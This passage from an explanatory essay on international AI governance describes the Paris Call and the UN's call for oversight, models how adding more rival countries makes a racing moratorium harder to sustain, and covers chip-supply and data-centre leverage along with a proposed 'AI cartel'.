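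Other governments have tried to fill the gap. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but that the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

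Neither initiative changes the payoffs in a race between the United States and China, though they could make a later agreement easier to write, for instance by settling what counts as a serious incident. An agreement to limit frontier training still looks a long way off, mainly because neither government has shown that it considers the race dangerous enough to stop.

### Where other countries fit

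A two-player model leaves out every other country with a national AI programme. That is a reasonable simplification for the frontier, because no other country is close enough to change who comes first by racing or holding back.

More players would make restraint harder. Suppose a country needs 60% confidence that nobody else is racing, as in the RAND example with *c* = 2, and each rival has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement. A single rival easily meets that threshold, but with five independent rivals, the chance that all of them comply falls to 59%, just below it. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to make a moratorium less stable. The calculation matters only for countries that could build the dangerous system, but cheaper training could increase their number.

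*The Closing Window* suggests that a deal between the United States and China could work if each brought in its allies, and that this would become harder as more countries refused to side with either. Many national AI programmes exist because governments want to be independent of both. India and the United Arab Emirates, for example, might not accept limits that two richer countries had negotiated without them.

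Some of these countries could also make an agreement work. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control part of the chip supply. They could refuse to supply a country that breaks the rules, which could reduce its chance of coming first and so its reason to race. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates host data centres where a country breaking the rules might rent computing power, so inspectors would need access there too. Vaynman and Volpe propose using this kind of commercial power through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, perhaps through separate hardware, and shut out companies that refused to follow this standard.
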